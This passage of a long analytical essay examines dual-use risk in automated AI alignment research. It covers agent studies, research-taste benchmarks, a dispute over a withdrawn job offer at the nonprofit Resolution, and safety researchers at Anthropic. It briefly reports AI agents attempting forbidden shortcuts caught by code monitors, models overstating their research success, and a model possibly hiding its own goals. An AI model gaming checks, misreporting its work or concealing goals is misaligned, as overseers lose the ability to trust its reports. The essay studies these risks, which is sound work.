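How serious the objection is depends on what AI systems can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

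1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper.
3. Other AI monitors checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and compared it with the paper.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on several safety benchmarks and checked that its general abilities hadn't suffered.

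On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40%, but a geometric mean of zero.

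For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On the seven faults these people addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The result is still impressive for agents that cost about $4 an hour.

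In a smaller study, the same team had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results are good news for Resolution, since they show that AI can automate some real alignment work. They also make Ngo's objection more concrete. The literature survey, the shared results and the training loop would all be useful to someone trying to make models more capable. The system already measured scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following to check that they didn't fall. Chen and colleagues have published the code, and somebody could change it to reward the agents for raising those scores instead. They didn't test this change, so their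 results don't show how well it would work, but it would require a new target rather than a new kind of system.

### Choosing what to work on

Fixing a known fault, when a test for it already exists, does not involve the judgement that Resolution's founders worry about. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of that judgement by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. An AI model had written the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal clearly higher.

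The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The team estimated that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing could explain the scores of nearly all the other models, including some that were excellent at other tasks. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

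People found the task hard too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Because nobody carried out the proposals, a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. The test is decent evidence that models couldn't yet replace experienced researchers, but weak evidence of how far behind they were.

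Models did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test mostly about ordinary AI development. To separate research judgement from programming skill, the test had the model design experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The eight tasks included selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. The team recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

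They measured how much computing time the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months. Their final scores doubled only about every 15 months, so the models were mainly getting quicker at reaching good results.

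Taken with *TASTE*, this result doesn't show that AI is already better than people at capabilities research and worse at alignment. The contrast could come entirely from how easy the work was to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models on measured results, in tasks they had designed to be easy to score, whereas Baig and colleagues compared models with human opinion. One of the subjects in *TasteVal* was also an alignment problem, making models resist hostile prompts.

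Jaffe and Sherburn tested that possibility more directly. For four tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Such drops would be expected if models depend on clear feedback, but with only four tasks, neither was statistically significant. The models were also at an unfair disadvantage because the human experts had known how the score worked.

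Capabilities research also has parts that AI does badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI had models try to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the models overstated their success. However, Owen and Bye say AI can already do open-ended improvement of a defined score, which suggests that a repurposed version of Chen and colleagues' system would add little to what is already available.

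*TasteVal* provides similar evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no wholly new component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The AI proposals fell well short, mostly because the models were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Similarity to published work is an imperfect measure of good ideas, but there is little sign here that models have good judgement about capabilities and lack it only for alignment.

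### Does measurable work come first?

So far, the evidence suggests that in both fields AI is good at improving a clear score and much worse at deciding what is worth doing. That could still favour capabilities research if more of it has a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it does. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of Resolution's founders, co-wrote the paper, and Resolution's launch announcement recommends it, so the founders are well aware of the difficulty.

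The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. To make a model better at programming, a developer can train it, test it and try again, but they can't safely test whether a superhuman model would betray people by putting it in charge of something important. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results mean for the real system. Chen and colleagues share this concern and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

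A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share m of a project is easy to measure, and AI does that part s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − m + m/s)

Suppose that a capabilities project and an alignment project each take 12 months, that 90% of the capabilities work and 50% of the alignment work is easy to measure, and that AI does the measurable work ten times as fast. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real shares.

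| | Capabilities project (months) | Alignment project (months) | Alignment finishes later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| AI does measurable work ten times as fast | 2.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 months |
| AI also does the rest twice as fast, in both fields | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 months |

In this example, automation speeds up alignment, but alignment still lags behind capabilities. The last row is surprisingly favourable to Resolution. Even though it assumes that every improvement in judgement spills over completely to capabilities, the delay shrinks by more than half, because alignment had more work left that requires judgement. So the spillover may be worth accepting if Resolution can improve AI's judgement, but Resolution could widen the gap if it mostly builds faster ways to run experiments. In both cases, powerful AI arrives sooner, which is itself a drawback.

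The calculation also assumes that the finished alignment work will be correct. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that it won't be, even if the AI systems doing it aren't deceptive. As with RLHF, the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones that people miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake in alignment might not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

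Researchers can also make mistakes that are hard to spot when they combine good evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. AI researchers then write ten reassuring papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.02%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 11%. AI researchers trained in the same way could easily share assumptions, and human reviewers may not notice.

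Resolution's reliance on theory is a sensible response because it makes some of alignment's fuzzy problems crisp. A proof is much easier to check than an opinion about what a superintelligence will do. But it is still hard to check whether the definitions are the right ones and whether a theorem about a simplified system applies to a real one.

### What a dual-use review would have to examine

Resolution will produce several kinds of output, and some are much more likely than others to speed up capabilities. A reviewer therefore can't settle Ngo's objection by checking a finished paper for dangerous details.

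| What Resolution might produce | How it could speed up capabilities | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about methods such as debate | Probably very little | Whether the method also makes training cheaper or models more useful |
| A theory of how neural networks learn | Companies could use it to train better models | Whether an engineer could apply it now, and how much it would save |
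| Agents and software that run experiments | They could run capabilities experiments too | How well they work when someone swaps the safety score for a capability score |
| Records of how good researchers make choices | Companies could train models to choose better experiments of any kind | Whether a model trained on them also improves at research outside alignment |

The records deserve the most attention. Resolution plans to gather data on human research judgement so that models can acquire more of it, and the 2026 tests suggest that AI lacks such judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a published forecasting model to see how much judgement matters. The model's probability that better judgement alone would set off runaway AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, but it suggests that such data could be far more valuable to an AI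 company than another coding tool.

For the software and the records, the reviewer should compare Resolution's version with tools anyone can already get, since only the difference counts as spillover. The test would have to cover alignment tasks as well as capabilities tasks, because the dual-use ratio compares the gains in each. If a tool made alignment experiments twice as efficient and capabilities experiments 10% more efficient, it would be a good candidate for release. If it doubled the efficiency of both, the case for release would depend on who else was likely to build it and how soon. Running the test means building a small automated capabilities researcher, so it would be best to run it privately and with little computing power.

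The reviewer also needs to check whether the alignment gains are real. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks and checks for cheating, which caught 39 of 1,601 attempts, are a good start for measurable faults. For work that is harder to measure, independent experts could look for assumptions that many of the results share. Otherwise a review might approve a tool for an apparent safety benefit that disappears after the acceleration has already happened.

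When Resolution reviews its work matters as much as the tests it applies. It has tied its review to publication, but it also hopes to share its automation software with related nonprofits and to help AI companies make their models better at alignment research. Either could speed up capabilities even if Resolution published no paper. NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks* offers a more useful model. It advises biology funders to review promising proposals before paying for the work, and to consider accidents, deliberate misuse and information hazards. An AI version would also need to consider spillover from safety research into capabilities.

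Irving understands the technical problem as well as almost anyone, but he would be reviewing his own organisation's central project. Coefficient Giving could appoint someone else and make part of the remaining $52 million depend on that person's approval. The conditions Resolution has announced encourage it to hire quickly and increase its need for computing power, and neither condition concerns spillover.

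## The job offer Resolution withdrew

In mid-2026, Resolution offered Richard Ngo a research job and then withdrew the offer because it thought his political opinions would make other people harder to hire. Ngo is an independent researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. At OpenAI he was on the governance team, which the podcast Manifold describes as focused on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. He concluded that an organisation that makes such decisions probably shouldn't be trusted with dual-use research.

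### What happened, according to Ngo

The story comes from Ngo, and so do the founders' reasons, which they might put differently.

He had informal conversations with Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, who already knew him. They offered him a job as a Staff Research Scientist working on agent foundations, where he would have done his own research and managed nobody. He signed a few days later.

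Soon afterwards, Ngo told Hoogland that he was planning to run a politics course again. He suggested running it before he joined, so that nobody would think it was part of his work at Resolution. It was probably the course he announced with his collaborator Samo Burja in *21st Century Civilization curriculum* (Ngo, 2025). That course is about how Western civilisation works and what they see as its decline, such as a reduced ability to build infrastructure quickly and keep crime low. Ngo says the course he discussed with Hoogland includes the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism, as well as psychoanalysis and a lot of writing from the community around LessWrong.

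Hoogland noted some controversial parts and set up a meeting. Once Ngo knew the founders were worried, he wrote that he wouldn't hold them to any commitments they wanted to reconsider. He also offered to help limit the risk to them, for example by leaving Resolution out of his Twitter profile. He expected them to raise concerns, or perhaps to ask him not to run the course. Instead, Hoogland and Murfet told him they wanted to withdraw the offer.

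Ngo later learned, in a long conversation with Irving, that his tweets concerned Irving more than the course did. The only tweets Irving cited were a thread about different views of nationhood, which had led to an exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Irving wanted to hire academics who were new to alignment, and he worried that they might not join if they heard about such tweets. Ngo didn't get the sense that any particular person had said so. Irving said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

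One commenter read the thread and saw no problem, since the discussion was abstract and the exchange with Piper was friendly. Another agreed that the thread was tame, but said that Ngo's 20 most recent posts included reposts of much more inflammatory material about race and immigration. An academic who looked him up might well have seen those reposts first.

### Ngo's argument

Safety-focused organisations often justify hazardous work by saying that they are careful. Ngo doubts that Resolution is careful in the way that matters, and his argument has roughly four steps:

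1. People should be comfortable with an organisation doing a lot of dual-use research only if it has certain virtues.
2. One of those virtues is holding to its principles under pressure.
3. Withdrawing a job offer over vague concerns about how other people might react suggests that an organisation lacks this virtue.
4. As AI becomes more powerful, people will struggle over who controls it, and alignment will be central to those struggles. An organisation that gives in easily will handle them badly.

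The third step is a claim about probability. Ngo says the virtues he wants are "pretty strongly anticorrelated" with decisions like withdrawing the offer, not that the withdrawal proves anything. He expects Irving to reject the description and say he was trying to create a comfortable place to work, which Ngo considers closely related to giving in.

He has a separate complaint about free inquiry, which he considers an extremely important principle for anyone leading a research organisation. He says he won't become less outspoken, but younger researchers with less money may decide some questions are too risky to pursue.

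Ngo also thinks Resolution's research will suffer. He believes the same principles govern agents at every scale, from a single mind to a whole society, so politics and economics can improve technical alignment work. For instance, he told the founders that colonialism is probably the best example of how more capable groups disempower less capable ones, and that people discuss AI risk too vaguely because they are afraid to analyse such history honestly. He accepts that an organisation could reasonably hire people only for research directions it has already chosen. But Resolution has so much money that it could become the main centre of principled alignment research, and he would be sorry if it were intellectually restrictive.

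Ngo gives Resolution credit too. Many organisations would have rejected him earlier or stopped replying, and he doesn't think withdrawing an offer for political reasons is much worse than never making one. He respects the founders for believing that there are deep theories of intelligence left to discover. He also thinks Irving can stand up to pressure when he decides to, but worries about when he will decide to. He blames himself for not mentioning the course before he signed, and for accepting the job without thinking harder about how joining might be bad.

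He still says he can't in good conscience recommend working at Resolution. He admits this depends heavily on his wider view that the alignment community keeps failing at its own goals, so readers who don't share that view have less reason to follow his advice.

### The longer case against the field

Ngo set out that wider view in a series of posts that began with *What just happened?* (2026). *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response by another LessWrong contributor, quotes his list of four mistakes he thinks the community is repeating. Two match his complaints about Resolution: doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, "especially building automated alignment researchers", and giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform. The contributor sympathises with him on both.

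The second post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, describes how Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pressed his new colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important to Google's later Gemini models. Ngo counts this among many cases in which people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite. He gives Irving some credit for leaving to work in government, but not a huge amount, because government offers a different kind of power.

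Irving has written that he thinks the arguments for safety work at AI companies are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo would like a fuller retrospective from him. That is a reasonable request, since Irving's record at two AI companies is much better evidence about how Resolution will handle capability spillover than a decision about one researcher's tweets. The evidence is mixed, because Irving contributed to the acceleration but left after noticing that it made him uneasy.

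### The case for the founders

Talking to someone and hiring them are different things. Resolution can read Ngo's essays and argue with him without employing him, whereas an early employee affects who else applies and what outsiders think of the organisation. One commenter listed several claims that could all be true:

- Ngo would do good research and treat his colleagues well.
- Some of his political attitudes are nonetheless mistaken and harmful, and people can reasonably take them as hostile.
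- Other good people would therefore be less likely to join Resolution or fund it.
- Hiring him would do more harm than good overall, even after counting the value of standing by a principle.

If so, the founders could decline to hire Ngo without being cowardly. They might know he is fair to work with but recognise that a stranger can't know this and has a decent reason to stay away. The commenter didn't think all the claims were true, but wouldn't rule it out without talking to several people Resolution hoped to hire.

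The founders can also appeal to intellectual diversity. Much of AI safety grew out of a small social world in and around Silicon Valley, and a second commenter argued that ideas like Ngo's have circulated there from the beginning. On this view, academics who have never been part of that world would bring more new ideas than Ngo would. The commenter also thought an organisation looking for conservative perspectives would learn more from religious conservatives or populists. If the commenter is right, Irving was defending the variety of thought that Ngo accused him of sacrificing.

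Others sided with Ngo, including some who dislike his politics. One of them was sometimes put off by his views but shared his worry about dual-use research, and saw it as part of a larger problem. People who do world-class intellectual work will have thoughts that make others uncomfortable, and many alignment researchers think about politics and strategy as part of the job. This commenter accepted that hiring Ngo would put some people off, but thought that people now expect far too much protection from colleagues whose politics seem crazy to them. An organisation that can't talk to people like Ngo might be excluding half of America. (Someone else objected that Ngo's opinions are not those of an average Republican voter.)

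The same commenter conceded that it takes skill to build a workplace for people with such different politics, and didn't know whether Resolution's founders should have tried. That seems fair. The founders had a plausible reason for their decision, but by Ngo's account they hadn't established that it was true. They could have asked a few of the academics they wanted to hire.

### Standing firm and holding back

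Ngo's argument assumes that an organisation that resists social pressure will also be careful with dangerous research, which is sometimes true. Ngo gives an embarrassing example of his own. He strongly downvoted a post criticising how the community dealt with AI companies, apparently because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. Someone so worried about a company's approval may not object when it does something reckless.

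But restraint often depends on caring what colleagues think. Conjecture expected people to keep secrets partly because anyone who leaked would lose their colleagues' trust in a small field. A researcher who doesn't mind disapproval would be harder to deter, and might publish a hazardous result after everyone else had asked them to keep it private.

| Situation | What restraint requires | Does it help to be unmoved by disapproval? |
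|---|---|---|
| A government or funder demands a hazardous method | Refusing | Yes |
| An employer is about to release something unsafe | Objecting, perhaps in public | Yes |
| Colleagues think a researcher's result is too dangerous to publish | Keeping it private, or at least waiting | No, it makes publication more likely |
| A researcher's favourite project would speed up AI | Dropping it | Not much, because the pressure comes from the researcher's own ambition |

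Ngo has good reason to care about the first two situations, since he expects struggles over who controls AI. But Resolution's main risk is capability spillover, and for that the last two seem at least as important.

Free inquiry and restraint have also conflicted on LessWrong. Ngo praises the early forum for encouraging unusual ideas. In 2010, a contributor called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that would punish people who had known about it and failed to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post, partly because he thought such ideas could harm the people who read them, and the deletion made it famous. Commenters on *What just happened?* still disagree about who was at fault. One thinks the post was fine by the standards of the time and that Yudkowsky overreacted. Another thinks that publishing a suspected information hazard is stupid if you believe the hazard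 is real, and obnoxious even if you don't.

The two values don't have to conflict, because an organisation can allow free discussion internally and still be careful about what it shares outside. MIRI's secrecy policy was meant to work this way. Ngo's case is different because his opinions are already public. If an organisation let its staff say anything in private but rejected applicants for what they said in public, it would get only part of the benefit of free discussion, since people who hoped to work there would learn to keep quiet before they arrived.

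### How much one decision shows

Even if firmness and restraint usually went together, a single hiring decision might say little about either. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Resolution would stand firm in a serious confrontation. If firm organisations would withdraw an offer like Ngo's 20% of the time, and weak ones 60% of the time, the chance falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

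That would be a big change, but if firm organisations would withdraw the offer 45% of the time, because they also care about the colleagues they might lose, the chance falls only to about 43%. These numbers are invented, and Ngo and his critics disagree mainly about which set is closer to the truth.

The lack of any complaint could count for or against the founders. If they gave in to people who only might object, they could do much worse when a government or a large donor actually objects. But organisations often give way on small matters so they can hold out on important ones, and a founder who thinks Ngo's tweets are a distraction from preventing a catastrophe may not feel obliged to defend them.

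Resolution's leaders have also shown some independence, for instance by staying out of the AI companies. Irving told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces a podcast, that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI development. According to his interviewer, Tom Reed, Irving thinks governments should already have begun to slow the race to superintelligence and should do so now. Irving also complained that no chief executive of a leading AI company wants to hear the argument. Ngo regards criticism of powerful people as some of the best evidence of integrity, especially when few others are making it. Irving does reasonably well by that test, although more people now call for a slowdown than once did.

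The timing of the withdrawal seems more troubling than the reason for it. Integrity norms include keeping commitments, and Ngo had already signed. The founders had some idea that he was controversial and could have read his tweets before making the offer. Paul Christiano's test of integrity is to imagine that everyone knows you are the kind of person who would make a particular choice. If applicants knew that Resolution might withdraw a signed offer over opinions it could have looked up beforehand, some would be reluctant to leave another job for it. The breach is less serious because Ngo sent a message releasing the founders from their commitments, and because he had failed to mention the course earlier. But an organisation could easily avoid this problem by deciding which public statements matter to it and checking for them before it makes an offer.

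### Would like-minded colleagues be more careful?

An organisation that hires people with similar views may find it easier to agree on what is dangerous and to keep it secret, but those people may also share the same blind spots. Which effect matters more depends partly on what one person is allowed to do.

Imagine five researchers, each of whom has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe.

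| | They all think alike | They judge independently |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can stop the project | 30% chance that it goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Any one of them can release the project | 30% | 83% |

A varied group is therefore much safer when one objection can stop a project, and much more dangerous when one enthusiast can release it. If Resolution wants to hire people who disagree, it should make it easy for any of them to pause a project and hard to publish alone. A permanent veto for everyone would also block a lot of good research, so an objection might instead lead to a review by somebody outside the team.

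The table assumes that the researchers' mistakes are independent, and political variety may do little to make them so. Two people can disagree about immigration and still miss the same flaw in an experiment. Ngo would answer that political and technical thinking are connected, but he would need to give examples of a political disagreement leading someone to notice a technical danger.

His disagreement with Resolution about its central plan is much more obviously relevant. To their credit, the founders offered him the job despite his document on the dangers of automating alignment research. But when they withdrew the offer over his politics, they lost a prospective colleague who had already written about his doubts about their riskiest project. Resolution could try to hire someone with conventional politics who would raise the same doubts. Oliver Habryka's warning about auditors who are too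 like-minded applies here too.

### Choosing people for their character

If an organisation's character matters this much, it would be natural to choose staff for their character too, but safety organisations seem to publish very little about how they do that. Conjecture said it preferred not to hire people who struggled to keep secrets, but the rest of its policy, like Apollo's norms, covers what people do after they join. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a safety organisation's hiring process predicts how its staff will later handle hazardous work.

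The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of AI safety, often judges people by whether they are "value-aligned", meaning they share its goals. Ngo points out that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, may well have been extremely value-aligned with the movement's stated principles, but he lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted. In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds that people in AI safety often treat charitable donations or veganism as signs that someone can be trusted, although these are signs of altruism rather than integrity.

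Good intentions didn't reliably produce restraint at OpenAI either. Ngo recalls that several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If an interviewer had asked those researchers whether they cared about safety, their sincere answers would have revealed little about what they would go on to build.

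Restraint is especially hard to look for because it leaves so little evidence. A member of ACS, a research group in Prague that studies systems made up of many agents, gave an example in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were limited by having no space to write down their reasoning, and how other software could make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways to improve capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and kept working on theory. It got almost no credit for this, and for a few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved.

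Without a record, anyone can claim to have held back an idea. Someone suggested that researchers could write down such an idea and publish a hash of the text, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what it says. Once other people had made the idea public, the researchers could release the text, and anyone could check that it matched the code. Another person had considered doing this but decided it was too much work, because showing that an idea was any good would require a careful write-up and perhaps experiments.

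Integrity is easier to see in people who do something dramatic. Ngo's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned publicly about the risks of AI. The ACS member replied that somebody with even better judgement might never have joined OpenAI, and then nobody would have listened to their warnings or praised their integrity. An organisation that looks for public acts of courage will therefore tend to find people who once took a powerful job and overlook those who turned one down. Ngo thinks communities should learn to notice such refusals, and will be more effective in the long run if they do.

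People who value integrity also disagree about what it requires. One commenter on *What just happened?* wrote that some take honesty to mean never lying, while others think it means giving people an accurate impression of every important fact. They also disagree about whether there is any moral rule against advancing AI capabilities. Hiring managers may then select people who share their own definition of integrity and regard everyone else as lacking it. Someone replied that once a community has settled on a set of virtues, its members find it harder to change them for their own convenience. That's an advantage over judging every action by its expected consequences, because the evidence about consequences keeps changing and people can always find an excuse in it.

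Screening could still be worth doing even if it doesn't work very well. Suppose that 20% of applicants would let ambition or pressure override their caution, and that a hiring process rejects half of them, along with 20% of everyone else. The share among those who pass is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

This is an improvement, but Resolution hopes to have at least 40 staff, and about five of those 40 would still be people it had meant to keep out. It would need rules that work even when some employees have poor judgement. Even an organisation with a much better hiring process would need such rules, because people change after they are hired, particularly when their work brings them money and status.

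### Researchers who drop their ideas easily

An organisation could look for a habit of mind rather than for virtue. *Dual-useness is a ratio* divides people who might do alignment research inside AI companies into those who get attached to one big idea and those who have lots of ideas and are more willing to abandon them. According to the essay, the second kind are likely to end up on projects with a much better dual-use ratio, because they can be choosy.

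The effect could be large. If one idea in five has a good ratio, someone committed to a single idea has a 20% chance that it is a good one. Someone who is willing to consider five independent ideas has a 67% chance that at least one is good:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

It is also more practical than screening for integrity, because an interviewer can ask applicants which projects they gave up and why. If a researcher says they stopped a promising project after realising that it would mostly help companies build stronger models, former colleagues can at least confirm the story.

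But having more ideas only helps people who judge them honestly. Ngo argues that it is easy to invent reasons why a line of research will do good, because the future could go so many ways. Someone who mainly wants a project that sounds good for safety also has five chances to find one. The essay predicts that most people in AI companies will settle for a barely adequate ratio, and a flexible person could settle sooner than a stubborn one.

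But Ngo also advises researchers to favour subjects that reward deep investigation over ones that merely look useful at the moment. Agent foundations, which Resolution had offered to hire him for, can take many years to produce anything. Such theoretical work needs people who will stay with a problem when nobody else sees the point of it, and people who drop ideas quickly might never finish it. They may be better suited to developing practical methods, where a project takes months and they can estimate its ratio from early results.

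An organisation probably has more influence over this habit than over anyone's character. Researchers can't easily drop a project if their salary or reputation depends on it, as the group in Prague discovered when it got little credit for holding back. Resolution could promise that people who stop a project because of its risks will keep their jobs and computing budgets, and it could count a well-explained decision to stop as a research result.

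## Safety researchers working at Anthropic

Researchers at a company that builds the most capable AI models can have a lot of money and status at stake when they decide whether something is too dangerous. Anthropic employs people who think AI could kill everyone. Some of them own shares in the company and help decide how the models it sells should behave.

### The case for careful builders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of AI causing a disaster depend on what developers do, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company could therefore make AI safer by helping to build it.

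In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can adopt and uses its good practices to attract staff. When someone joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If this works, it is a better defence than the inevitability argument. A company that only takes a careless competitor's place can claim credit only for being more careful than that competitor, but one that makes its competitors more careful has also improved their models. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy anyway. That is hard for anyone else to judge without knowing which practices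 competitors adopted because of Anthropic and how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it.

Oliver Habryka objected to the plan in 2023, while explaining why his organisation was closing its shared offices. As he understood it, Anthropic's leaders thought they were the good guys, and that doing a lot of capabilities research would give them influence once AI became really dangerous. He thought such a plan could work, but it relied on trusting those leaders. He felt hardly better able to judge their character than that of the leaders of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as just another competitor in an arms race.

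### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

Joe Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, mostly on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, he published an essay about leaving to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future, and thought Anthropic itself might well cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. In his view, neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems do the safety research in time, which Resolution also hopes they will do. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone.

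Carlsmith joined anyway because he thought the job might be his best way to help, and because he thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models, tell the public about it with some authority, and push for regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do such things, and that they outweighed its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the present situation when he imagined it without Anthropic.

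He noticed that this thought experiment depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. A world without Anthropic looks better if they would be doing safety research at nonprofits than if they would be building models at OpenAI. He was also wary of expecting Anthropic to do the right thing when it would cripple the business. That weakens his case considerably, because supporting a long pause could be one of the most useful things Anthropic ever did and also one of the most expensive.

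Carlsmith didn't think his choice depended on whether Anthropic was good on balance. To a first approximation, someone who joins a harmful organisation helps it do harm, but their work can do enough good to outweigh that. It might still be wrong to take part, as Bernard Williams thought it could be for George the chemist. Carlsmith's answer was an intuition that safety researchers he knew at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger, were right to be there, so people who don't share the intuition will need another argument.

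He also relied on a version of the inevitability argument. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway. He would have preferred an enforced global agreement to wait until people understood far better how to do it safely. Without one, he didn't think Anthropic had to stop on its own, because some competitors seem determined to carry on whatever anyone else does. He may be right, but Amodei has since written that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so competitors could make much the same argument about Anthropic.

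### Four worries about joining

Carlsmith considered several ways in which safety researchers could do harm by working at an AI company, even if their research was good.

Anthropic may already employ too many safety researchers. They could start to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and nonprofits and governments could run short of good people. Carlsmith accepted that joining would make this worse, because he thought his particular job was notably more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere.

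Carlsmith might also lose the freedom to speak. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could publish anything else, including about AI, if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous for a company, but they restrict the writing that matters most. If he found something badly wrong with the way Anthropic was shaping Claude's character, he would need the company's permission to write about it.

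Working there could distort his views as well. He had published many of them before he joined, so others can compare his later opinions with them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. He wouldn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because they might be right. That is reasonable, but if he becomes more optimistic, outsiders won't know whether he has learned something or has just been influenced by optimistic colleagues.

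People might take Carlsmith's move to Anthropic as an endorsement of the company. He wrote his essay partly to prevent this, and listed disagreements with the company in it. For example, he thought he was more worried about misalignment than most people there, and would plausibly push harder for regulation. The list helps people who read the essay, but many more will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI risk took a job at Anthropic.

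The essay is also vague about what would make Carlsmith think Anthropic should stop. He thought the company might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would justify this, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since the world might respond with serious regulation or might dismiss the pause and carry on. He couldn't name a test result that would settle whether to stop. This is probably how a sensible person would decide, but it gives outsiders no specific commitment to hold the company to.

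### The argument about shares

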